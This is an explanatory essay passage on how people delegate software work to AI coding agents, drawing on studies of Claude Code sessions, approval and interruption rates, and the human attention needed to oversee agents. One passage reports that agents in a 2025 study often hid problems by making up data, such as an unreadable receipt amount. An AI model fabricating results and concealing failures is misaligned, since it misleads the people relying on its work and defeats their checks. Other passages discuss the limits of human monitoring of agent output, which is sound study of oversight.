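Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how people delegate software work. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them by who made them. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

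A typical session had about four human prompts, and each prompt led to around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, for a total of roughly 40 actions. Someone using bounded calls would have to do many of those actions by hand or write a script for them. Even at 30 seconds each, doing all 40 by hand would take 20 minutes.

People who knew more about the task got more work out of each prompt. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. Part of this gap reflects differences in the tasks they brought. After controlling for the type and value of the task, the person's occupation, the month and the model, Anthropic found that each step up its five-point scale of expertise was associated with 9% more actions per prompt. That implies about 40% more actions for experts than for novices, compared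 with 140% more in the raw figures.

Experts therefore seem to delegate larger pieces of work to an agent, but the measure of expertise is partly circular. The model rated people as more expert if they gave precise directions, asked for particular checks, and corrected Claude more than it corrected them. Anyone who wrote a good specification would tend to get a higher rating, whatever they already knew about the subject.

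Results also varied with the user's expertise. A session counted as a verified success if firm evidence, such as passing tests, showed that the user got what they wanted. About 15% of novices' sessions were verified successes, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, and other users 5% to 7%. This supports part of the view that the human makes up the difference between short calls and agents, but expertise helps with agents too. A developer who knows the library's rules gives an agent better instructions and notices sooner when it goes wrong.

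Each of these sessions may be one part of a larger project. A developer may have divided up the project before opening Claude Code, much as developers in METR's trial broke up tasks of more than two hours, and the records don't show how. The records also leave out automated runs with no person in the session. These runs are a substantial share of activity and may include the largest pieces of work that people delegate.

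### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, so a new user begins with something close to step-by-step control. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people give up some of this control as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

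Yet experienced users interrupted Claude more often, stopping it partway through about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. If interruptions were independent, the chance of at least one in a four-turn session would rise from about 19% to 31%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every action to watching and stepping in. The higher rate fits that interpretation, but it doesn't show how many mistakes people missed while they weren't approving actions.

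The pattern is similar among API customers. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of actions on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step gets less practical as the number of steps grows, so people do the least checking on tasks whose steps are hardest to follow.

People's reasons for interrupting agents give some idea of what the agents lack. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction 32% of the time, and because Claude was slow or doing too much 17% of the time. Only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements. Goals probably change more often than that, because a user can wait for Claude to finish and put the new goal in the next prompt. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches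 (35%). It asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Among the company's staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

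Anthropic concludes that models can handle more independence than people give them, and cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. But METR's estimate is based on how long the tasks take people, while the 45 minutes is how long the agent ran, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The median of 45 seconds could also be short because most requests were small, such as renaming a button.

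### What agents do between check-ins

Records of prompts and turns show little about how an agent's work differs from a person's. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents and people directly on tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers built software that turns records of computer activity, such as clicks and commands, into an outline of each worker's steps, and used it for both people and agents.

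The agents' steps matched people's to a promising degree, but the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including design work that people did by eye in ordinary applications. Someone who splits a job the way they would do it themselves may therefore give a model pieces that don't suit it. For example, a person making a poster might place the picture, adjust the text and choose colours as separate steps, while an agent would write one program that draws the whole poster.

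The agents also did worse work, and they often hid the problems by making up data. This is a good reason to check between steps. If an agent can't read a scanned receipt and makes up the amount, the total in the finished expenses report will look normal. A person who had asked for the amounts in a separate call could compare them with the receipts before using them in the report. These agents were from 2025, and current ones may make up less data.

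### When people can't read it all

Checking takes attention, which heavy users of agents are already short of. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Output per employee rose as people adopted the tools, but the researchers identify human attention as the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

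Bounded calls would make the waiting worse, because the work stops after every answer until somebody sends the next request, while an agent completes a series of actions before it stops. Anthropic's employees are probably among the heaviest users of agents, so most workplaces won't have reached this point.

They also can't realistically read everything their agents write. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that doing so would take even non-technical employees half their working week. In response, employees build tools that show them what their agents are doing, and monitor the process as a whole. The safety argument for bounded calls depends on somebody reading the outputs. At this volume, that would leave an employee half the week for planning, specifying and everything else, and if the agents wrote twice as much, reading would take the whole week.
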